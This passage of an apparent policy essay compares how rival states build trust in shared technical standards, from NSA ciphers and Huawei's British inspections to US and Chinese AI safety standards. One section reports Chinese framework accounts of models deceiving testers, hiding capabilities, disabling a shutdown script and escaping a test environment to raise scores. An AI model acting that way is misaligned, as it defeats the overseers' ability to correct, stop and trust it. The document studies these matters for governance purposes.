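Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, told Computer Business Review that the agency had analysed both ciphers for several years and that outside researchers had studied them since 2014. He called them "good block ciphers with solid security". He said the agency had gone to ISO because an international standard is often the best way to get strong algorithms into products that American national security depends on.

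This motive is plausible, since a government would take a big risk by filling its own equipment with ciphers it knew to be weak. It would have been more persuasive coming from the NSA's defensive division, but Curtis Dukes, who had led that division, told Reuters that his unit had not developed Simon and Speck, and that there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed them.

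The delegates never found a backdoor. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018), the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that there was one. Ashur and Luykx give a technical reason for doubt. A fully published block cipher with a hidden shortcut that only the NSA could use would amount to a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message but only one party can unlock it. Known methods of public-key encryption need much heavier mathematics than the simple operations in Simon and Speck. It was easier to imagine that the NSA knew of an ordinary weakness that academics had not yet discovered, and the unanswered questions in Berlin were about that possibility.

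In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, which companies and armed forces attach to goods to track them. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* welcomed the decision and argued that such tags have too little power and circuitry for most encryption. The tag standards came from a different subcommittee, which deals with automatic identification, so one part of ISO accepted ciphers that another had rejected. The tag specialists may have seen a stronger practical need, or been less worried that NSA had designed the ciphers.

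### Why AES needed less trust

The AES cipher used in 802.11i also came from an American government process, but a very different one. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, invited anyone in the world to propose a new encryption standard, and in 1998 it accepted 15 candidates. Designers had to explain their choices and describe the attacks they knew about. They then spent two years publicly trying to break one another's ciphers. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over several American entries.

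Rijndael's design shows what the Simon and Speck critics were missing. One common attack follows a small difference between two messages through the cipher, hoping that it develops in a predictable way. Daemen and Rijmen proved that any such path through four rounds must pass through at least 25 substitutions, and the chance of getting through each one as predicted is at most 2⁻⁶. The chance for a whole path is therefore at most

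(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

An attacker has only 2¹²⁸ different blocks to try, so no single path of this kind is useful. AES also has at least ten rounds. Any competent mathematician can check the proof, whether or not they trust Belgium or the United States.

The NSA also studied the finalists, and despite the contest it could in principle have kept an attack to itself. But it had not designed the winner, and many skilled people had a professional interest in finding a flaw first. This protection came from the way NIST ran the contest rather than from NIST's endorsement, which it later gave to Dual EC as well.

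### Distrust or commercial rivalry

In 2003 and 2004 the fight over WAPI was mainly commercial. *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)*, a 2006 blog post, explains that Chinese manufacturers were paying high patent royalties to companies such as Intel, and that the mandate would have reversed the payments. American firms would have objected to compulsory partnerships with their competitors even if China had published the cipher from the start. They did distrust those competitors, but were afraid of losing chip designs rather than of Chinese spying on wireless networks.

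Security fears probably mattered more to the other countries that voted in 2006, though those countries also had practical reasons to prefer a standard already in millions of laptops. A later vote gives a rough way to separate the security reasons from the practical ones. China resubmitted WAPI in October 2009, when SMS4 had been public for more than three years, and a majority of the votes cast in January 2010 were in favour, according to Linux Wireless. The main opponents were the American and British national bodies, which now worried about keeping WAPI in step with IEEE's updates.

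This suggests that secrecy had lost WAPI some support in 2006, though the comparison is imperfect because China had also changed its proposal. The China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) proposed a separate standard that would exist alongside 802.11i instead of replacing it. China still refused to adopt 802.11i at home, citing "security loopholes and structural weaknesses". Some of its worry about foreign technology seems to have been sincere. A Huawei executive told Gao that fear of backdoors in Microsoft's software had already led Beijing to require Chinese versions of Linux in government offices.

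Commerce had much less to do with the defeat of Simon and Speck. The NSA was not selling anything, and several of its leading critics came from friendly countries. Sony had designed one of the two lightweight ciphers that ISO already recognised, so Japan's delegation might have had a competing interest, but the emails Menn saw were about the NSA's motives. There was also a technical argument against the NSA's ciphers. AES already works well for most purposes, so delegates had little to lose by rejecting them. A device maker with no other workable cipher might have accepted much more doubt.

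### What a proposer has to disclose

WAPI's critics needed to see the whole cipher early enough to attack it before voting. Dual EC shows that this is not enough, because a complete specification can include numbers chosen for a hidden purpose. The proposer therefore also has to show where every fixed value came from. For Dual EC, the NSA could have generated P and Q with a published random procedure, so that nobody would know d.

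The Simon and Speck case shows that designers should also publish the reasons for each design choice and the results of their own attacks on the design, in enough detail for others to repeat those attacks. It would also have helped if someone other than the designers had edited the draft and answered the objections. As WAPI's foreign critics found, a company also has to be able to build the product without going through a competitor chosen by the proposer's government.

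Some doubts would remain even after all this. If the NSA had answered "no" when delegates asked whether it knew of further attacks, they could not have checked the answer, and after Dual EC many would not have believed it. An argument like the one for AES is more useful between rivals because it holds no matter who makes it.

AI safety tests are harder to open up in this way. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret, but the questions in an AI test for biological weapons risks have to stay hidden. A government could still publish how it chose the questions and why it set the pass mark, but a suspicious rival would have to trust the questions without seeing them or find some way to inspect them in private.

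## 2018 to 2024: a shared 5G standard and a divided equipment market

In June 2018, engineers from American, Chinese and European companies completed the first full standard for 5G mobile networks. Two months later, Australia barred Huawei, China's largest maker of network equipment, from supplying its 5G networks. The United States, Britain and Canada later imposed their own restrictions. But phones in all four countries use the same 5G standard as phones in China, and Huawei still helps to write it.

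### One standard from rival companies

The standard comes from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a joint venture of standards organisations from the United States, China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and India. Company engineers do most of the work, submitting technical proposals to working groups that normally decide by consensus.

In 2016 the companies disagreed over error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a radio message so that the receiver can repair it if some bits arrive wrong. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, favoured a type called LDPC, while Huawei led support for polar codes. The working group chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the short control messages that manage a connection. Any company could simulate both codes and compare their error rates, so none had to rely on a rival's claims.

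The companies also had money at stake. A firm with a patent on a technique in the standard generally promises to license it on fair terms, and can then collect royalties from manufacturers that use it. Huawei and Qualcomm both own many 5G patents.

### What British inspectors found in Huawei's code

A network supplier knows its equipment in detail and updates its software for years, so a government that distrusts the supplier has to worry about future updates as well as the current software. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. In February 2020, American officials alleged that Huawei could secretly use the access points that networks provide for police wiretaps, but they published no proof and Huawei denied the allegation.

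The best public evidence comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw their technical work. A board that included officials, telecom operators and a Huawei executive reported on the centre each year.

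The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* says that in 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many of the flaws were basic, such as default login details and weak cryptography.

The inspectors also could not be sure the source code they read was the code used in Huawei's products. Programmers write human-readable source code, and a "build" process turns it into the binary code that a machine runs. A company could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. The centre therefore tried to build Huawei's products itself and compare the results with what Huawei delivered. By early 2019 Huawei had achieved a repeatable build for only one product, and no British operator could use that version. The cause seems to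 have been disorder rather than concealment, since Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and tools that their makers no longer supported.

This improved during 2019, when the centre matched source code to binaries for eight product builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). But each match was a special project, and British officials doubted that Huawei could keep it up. Britain's four operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse each version separately. When Huawei fixed a set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment, it introduced another major one.

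Both reports state that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This was only partly reassuring, because any capable attacker, including the Chinese state, could exploit a careless mistake. The inspections were much better evidence of Huawei's competence than of Beijing's intentions. Britain also had no equivalent centre for Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's European competitors, so the reports do not show how much worse Huawei's code was than theirs.

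Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* accepted the findings as "vital input" and pointed to a $2 billion programme to improve its software. The board replied in effect that Huawei had a budget for the work but no plan. Still, the two sides had worked together with limited trust. Huawei let inspectors who answered to a foreign intelligence agency read its source code, a considerable concession even for a company that wanted British contracts. The inspectors normally reported flaws to Huawei and the operators at the same time, but in 2019 they withheld the details of one serious flaw from Huawei until Britain could protect its networks.

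### How American sanctions undermined the inspections

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send them most goods and technology covered by American export rules. Huawei had stockpiled components and could replace many American parts with its own designs, so the immediate effect was limited. But the department had also listed Huawei's British subsidiary, which owned the evaluation centre, and this delayed some of the inspectors' tools and equipment.

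In January 2020 Britain decided that it could manage the risk. It excluded Huawei from the core of the 5G network, which handles the most sensitive functions, and limited the company to 35 percent of the access network, which connects phones to masts.

Washington tightened its rules that May to cover chips that Huawei had designed with American software or that other companies made for it with American equipment. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to fit unfamiliar processors into old designs or create a supply chain free of American technology, which it called a "truly Herculean task". Inspectors might never gain confidence in products made in a hurry with untested tools. The rules also appeared to stop Huawei from sending some equipment and designs to the evaluation centre, so officials began trying to move the centre into a separate company.

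In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* gives the American sanctions as the reason. Political pressure may also have contributed, since the United States had been pressing for a ban and 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei in March. But the technical argument was sound. Britain had found a way to check equipment from a company it did not trust, and the American sanctions made those checks much harder.

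### What removal cost

Warman (2020) told parliament in a ministerial answer, *Telecommunications*, that the British ban could cost the industry up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The US communications regulator estimated that small operators needed about $5 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. Congress first provided $1.9 billion and approved the rest only in December 2024.

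The European Union moved more slowly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed that mobile operators remove equipment from high-risk suppliers within 36 months, and member states later asked for flexibility (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) cites an estimate that removal would cost up to $46 billion, about three times what the Commission had suggested. The estimate may be too high, because it comes from the research arm of GSMA, which represents the operators who would pay. In November 2026 member states reportedly dropped the idea of formally naming risky countries, though Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

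Some operators want technical tests to decide which manufacturers are excluded. Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026) quotes an executive at Magenta Telekom who favours "objective certification" over exclusion based on origin. 3GPP and GSMA have already developed a common security assessment for network equipment, and Huawei's 5G products passed it in 2020. Britain kept its ban because ministers could not learn from a certificate for a current product how Huawei would maintain it under sanctions or what Beijing might later order the company to do.

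Removing a supplier can also make networks less safe. The NCSC warned that immediately ending the use of new Huawei equipment would have severe consequences because Britain had so few alternatives. If most networks depend on one or two manufacturers, a single flaw or supply failure affects more networks.

### The American exemptions for standards work

The Entity List meant that a company could break the law by answering a technical question in a standards meeting while Huawei's delegates were in the room, though Washington apparently did not intend this. Engineers at these meetings explain technology to everyone present, and an explanation can count as an export under American rules.

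The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a temporary licence in May 2019 that covered work on 5G standards. It removed that provision in August because it thought the existing rules, which generally do not restrict published information, were enough. Companies were still unsure, and the bureau later issued three broader exemptions.

| Date | Whom American companies could share with | What they could share | For what work |
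| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology | Writing or revising a standard in a recognised standards organisation |
| September 2022 | Everyone on the Entity List, unless another restriction applied | The same, plus low-level software and specified encryption items | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard meant for publication |
| July 2024 | Listed parties, including those under the other restrictions | The same as in 2022 | The same, plus mandatory standards and work on standards already published |

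"Low-level" here means items that the United States does not specifically control, or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) covered only Huawei, so an American engineer could discuss such technology with Huawei's staff present but might need a licence if a smaller listed company was also there. Participants often did not know which companies the others worked for.

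The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exemption to the whole list, but lifted only one kind of licence requirement. Since the 2020 rule, the government had added more than 400 parties to the list under other provisions, so companies still had to check the legal basis of each listing. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

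The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) removed qualifying standards work from the scope of the export regulations. In the rule, it acknowledged that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. The scale of the withdrawal is uncertain because the bureau gave no count of the companies or meetings affected and drew its evidence largely from industry groups that wanted looser rules, though it had little reason to exaggerate harm from its own regulations.

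The withdrawal could also harm security. One commenter warned that large companies shut out of meetings might keep the vulnerabilities they discovered to themselves. Several commenters wanted protection for tests done after a standard is published. Another asked the bureau to cover more of the work done before publication, including "plugfests", private events where competitors connect unreleased products to find out why they don't work together. The 2024 rule covers work on a standard that is already public or meant for publication, if the work involves only the permitted technology.

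The bureau granted these exemptions out of self-interest, and none of them depended on greater trust in Huawei. It judged that losing American influence over standards threatened national security more than releasing some low-level technology did. The same calculation limits what the exemption covers. A discussion of how to test an AI model for weapons risks could fall outside it if the discussion involved more tightly controlled technology, or if the participants did not intend to publish the resulting standard.

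### The New IP proposal

The export rules threatened to drive companies out of shared standards bodies, but they did not produce a second 5G standard. A proposal for the internet came closer to splitting a standard. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, to design a new "protocol system" for future networks. Huawei called the idea New IP, after the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules that computers use to address and forward data.

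The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open engineering group, maintains the existing protocols. Moving the work to the ITU would have given governments a larger role, and critics feared the new design would also make it easier for states to control their citizens' internet use. Huawei said it wanted to extend and redesign IP for new services by 2030, according to the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet. In an earlier discussion paper, the Internet Society (2020) warned that a new system would probably lead to several networks that could not work together, which would defeat much of the new system's purpose.

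*Internet Evolution Approaches* (Badran, 2022) records that supporters renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communications Networks" in July 2020. ETNO, which represents European telecom operators, opposed it under both names. That December, two ITU study groups considered whether to start formal work on it. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and all 27 EU members objected, and the groups did not reach the necessary consensus. They also could not agree to keep discussing the proposal, according to RIPE NCC's *Status update ITU discussions* (2021).

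RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, had opposed New IP. It considered the matter "put to rest", though a member of its community replied that supporters might try again at a later ITU conference. The plan was still an outline when it failed, so nobody can say whether it would have split the internet. Its opponents had practical objections as well as suspicions, and many doubted the world needed a second set of protocols.

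### Why the 5G standard survived

3GPP finished further versions of its standard in 2020, 2022 and 2024, after the United States listed Huawei. Rivals can therefore keep developing a common standard after a trade split. Three features of 5G probably helped, although a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

Patents gave companies on both sides a reason to stay with the shared standard. Huawei can earn royalties on phones sold in countries that ban its base stations, and a manufacturer that left the standard might still need many of the same patents for a replacement. But colour television split into rival standards even though PAL used some of SECAM's patents.

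Economies of scale were probably more important. A chip designer can spread its costs over billions of phones if they all follow one standard. China had tried its own 3G system, which its largest operator launched in 2009 with a limited choice of handsets. For 4G, China backed a variant of the common standard. But savings keep countries on a common standard only while governments care enough about them. France, for example, had accepted more expensive televisions to protect its manufacturers.

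Rival states needed little trust to share the 5G standard because compatibility is easy to test. Governments disagreed over whether the equipment was secure, which even inspectors with access to the source code struggled to establish.

Encryption within the standard is an exception. 3GPP offers several ciphers, including AES, which the United States approved, and ZUC, which Chinese researchers designed. Outside cryptographers found a weakness in an early version of ZUC, and the designers fixed it before 3GPP adopted the cipher in 2011. Networks can choose among the ciphers, so neither country has to rely on the other's. An AI safety standard could likewise allow more than one testing tool, but each government would still have to decide whether to believe results from the tool it had not chosen.

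## 2017 to 2026: the AI safety standards written so far, and who accepts them

American and Chinese experts have written AI standards in the same committee since 2018, and in 2023 both governments signed a declaration on the catastrophic risks of AI. Neither effort produced a shared test for dangerous capabilities. Each country has its own documents on testing, and the tests they describe mostly look for different things.

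### ISO's AI committee and its management standard

In late 2017 ISO and the IEC created SC 42, a joint subcommittee on AI. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, was then a senior director at Huawei. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its early work included a common vocabulary for AI and a guide to managing AI risks.

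ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the best-known ISO/IEC standard on AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company that wants a certificate must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and assess how its systems might affect people and society. It must also compare its safeguards with a list in the standard and give reasons for leaving any out. An outside auditor then checks that the company follows its own procedures. The Responsible AI Institute's *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?* says the standard emphasises documentation and process control. It argues that neither 42001 nor the main American and European frameworks fully settle how much authority to give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

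China adopted 42001 as a national standard in 2024. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and Chinese companies hold certificates too. But the standard doesn't limit what a model may be capable of. A laboratory that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon might still pass if it recorded the finding and gave reasons for accepting the risk. Much of 42001 was drafted before the release of ChatGPT, which may be part of the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that committees developed most AI risk management standards for narrow systems, before frontier models arrived.

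### Bletchley, Seoul and the Chinese companies' promises

Business Recorder reported that 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, acknowledging the "need for international action" on AI. The United States and China both signed. The declaration recognised that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm, but because it left each country to choose its own policies, it would have been hard to break, and signing took very little trust.

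Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If it could not keep a model below that point, it would not develop or release the model. Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, signed the commitments, but China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) takes China's absence as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits.

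The Seoul promise is strict, but each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. Z.ai's record suggests that outsiders can learn little from a company's signature. Two years after Seoul, Z.ai had still published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, the model that CAISI tested.

China's nearest counterpart is a set of AI safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. The commitments had no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. The promise of openness seems to have had limited effect, since SemiAnalysis later found few Chinese models with published safety results.

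### China's framework and national standard

The most detailed Chinese account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and has released a new version of the framework every September since 2024. The regulator's data and technology centre, a state research academy, other research institutes and companies helped draft version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

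Each version of the framework covers more than the last. The first dealt with flaws in AI systems and risks in their use. The second added wider effects, such as those on employment, and the third pays much more attention to agents and robots. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

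Several of the dangers in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) would be familiar to an American AI laboratory. The committee warns of models that deceive their testers or hide what they can do. It describes reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also asks whether self-improving AI might develop beyond human foresight and control.

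This concern had grown over several years. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found that version 2.0 showed growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. But according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate is more about whether it could threaten humanity.

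China also has a more specific national standard for public chatbots and similar services, GB/T 45654. It was published in April 2025 and took effect that November (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard is formally "recommended", but the regulator can enforce it through the safety assessment that many companies must file before they offer a generative AI service to the public.

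### American guidance

American guidance is voluntary as well. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage risks, but the organisation decides which ones to accept. The US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, focuses more on testing.

Some of the newer American work covers how to measure a model, whatever the danger in question. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that CAISI's draft document NIST AI 800-2 covers how to design, run and use automated benchmarks. It says NIST AI 800-3, which covers statistics, addresses evaluations that rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different measures of performance or fail to report uncertainty properly. Both documents are good candidates for sharing because a Chinese statistician can check the mathematics without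 trusting CAISI, and because Sheehan and Singer consider the science of measurement immature everywhere, including in China.

The US government relies on agreements with companies for much of its AI testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). In September, President Trump convened executives who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

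### How each side would test for biological misuse

The most relevant American text on biological misuse is NIST AI 800-1, whose second draft appeared in January 2025. Its closest Chinese counterpart is TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that became the basis for the national standard.

| | American draft (NIST AI 800-1) | Chinese document (TC260-003) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as dangerous | The extra help a model gives to someone who wants to do serious harm | An answer that contains prohibited content |
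| Threshold | Each developer decides what risk to accept | At least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable, and the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse |
| Tester | The developer, ideally with outside experts | The company offering the service, or a third party it hires |
| If the model fails | The developer should add safeguards or hold back the release, but faces no legal penalty under the draft | The company may be unable to complete the filing it needs to launch |

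The Chinese document, TC260-003, is stricter in form, because it contains numerical requirements and a regulator backs it. It told companies to watch for models that could help make biological weapons, but set no test for this, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that a later draft dropped the mention of these weapons. They also describe a benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) that classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

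A pass mark of 95 percent makes sense for content that does a little harm each time it appears, but it is much too low for a weapon that someone needs to build only once. If a model just meets the minimum and each attempt to get around a refusal has an independent 5 percent chance of success, a person who tries 20 times has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer would rarely be enough to make a weapon, but a regulator worried about biological attacks would not choose this measure.

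The American draft has the better test for weapons risk but lets developers apply it themselves, so two honest companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a somewhat stronger rule. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

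Even with greater trust, neither government would have much use for the other's test results, because the two texts call for testing different things. Capability tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek's new risk policy are closer to the American approach, so Chinese testers can evidently test for the same things, though no Chinese rule seems to require it.

### What each side includes in "safety"

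The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese standards use it broadly. The first group of prohibited answers in TC260-003 covers violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state. Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's focus on information content as "unwavering", even as its experts take up newer risks. The benchmark that Chen reported in July 2026 was meant to address data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

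Other Chinese texts also cover economic and foreign policy. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists the nine principles of "ethical safety" in TC260's May 2026 guidelines, ranging from keeping humans in control to rejecting monopolies. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) notes that the guidelines create no new rules. Framework 3.0 lists supply chains among its safety risks and accuses certain countries of using export controls to cut others off from chips and software. It does not name the United States, but the US government could hardly adopt the whole framework without condemning its own export controls.

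American work on AI testing also has political aims. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI, including tracking competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries, and shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. A Chinese official who read that list could reasonably wonder whether a CAISI standard was partly meant to sell American AI. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it measured how often they repeated what it called misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. A model whose answers about Taiwan satisfied CAISI might fail a Chinese content test, and vice versa.

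The two governments could leave political content out of a shared standard and test only for dangers they both recognise, such as help with biological weapons. Each would keep its own content rules at home. They would have to agree on what counts as political content, which is harder because Chinese testers tend to treat weapons questions as one more type of forbidden speech.

### Where the concerns overlap

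The most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts is by Siddiqui and colleagues, including Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear safety methods. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own public. Researchers read the documents in the original languages and extracted 430 passages, labelling each with the risk or governance method it discussed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion.

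| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on data and computing power, legal liability, pilot schemes |

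The two countries agree more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. On governance, they agree most on methods that commit a government to the least, such as consulting people. There is little agreement on liability and controls on computing power, which impose real costs on companies.

The moderate grades also leave out important differences. Both countries want evaluations, but American documents emphasise weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese ones put more weight on politically sensitive content. Both accept outside auditors, but American documents treat them as desirable in themselves, and some Chinese ones present them as an option for companies that can't do the work alone. On cyber misuse, a Chinese standard mentioned malware, while American documents also expressed a fear that American investment or technology would strengthen a rival's hackers.

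These grades are subjective, and the study did not measure how consistently different readers would label the same passage. Its American material also relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump has since withdrawn. The study predates all three versions of China's framework, so the overlap on loss of control is probably greater now.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend discussing ordinary product safety, such as reliability, in bodies like ISO and leaving national security to talks between governments. This division fits SC 42's experience, but the standards body would then avoid the biological and cyber risks that make shared AI standards most urgent.

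### The Singapore Consensus and the institutes' network

Scientists have found it easier than governments to agree on what to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

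On biology and chemistry, the contributors want studies of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Chinese scientists have now signed on to this American definition of the danger. The contributors also call for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

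However, the contributors took part as individuals, and the text, which describes itself as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, binds no company or government. Two people from China's government-linked CAICT contributed, as did people from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, but the list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI or any other part of the US government. Some of the same scientists met in London in April 2026 and signed a statement urging countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

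In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined one of Meta's open-weight models to see how well their methods matched. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts and its performance in several languages. Even though these governments were friendly, they did not start with weapons-related tests. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

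China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. It had no national institute in 2024, but neither did Kenya, which joined, so this is unlikely to be the whole reason. In February 2025 several leading Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to serve as a counterpart to institutes abroad. While China remains outside the network, members can make their tests comparable with one another's without making them comparable with Chinese tests. Singapore belongs to the network and also hosts the scientists' meetings, so it may be the best-placed country to share methods between the network and China.

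### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that six governments and ten companies signed at first and that others could join later. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

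The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare them. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but each country can choose its own standards.

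*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, still took part in the discussion. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. The missing signatories matter more for a common standard than the text's limitations, because OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted commitments that the US government has not, and no Chinese developer has accepted them.

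Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in Barbados for a wider, multilateral framework for AI risks. He urged member states to develop it within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

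The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This is a version of the view that trust follows rules. It works well inside a country, where a regulator can ground an airliner, but the UN has no such power over an American or Chinese laboratory.

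Unlike the Paris Call and the institutes' network, the United Nations includes both the United States and China. In 2024, China co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on AI. But that resolution was general, and a testing regime within a year would be far more ambitious than anything the two countries have accepted so far.

### Are process standards easy because they demand little?

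Critics of standards like ISO/IEC 42001 can argue that rivals agree on them only because the standards require paperwork. The assurance game supports part of this argument, since a company that keeps records loses little if its competitors keep none.

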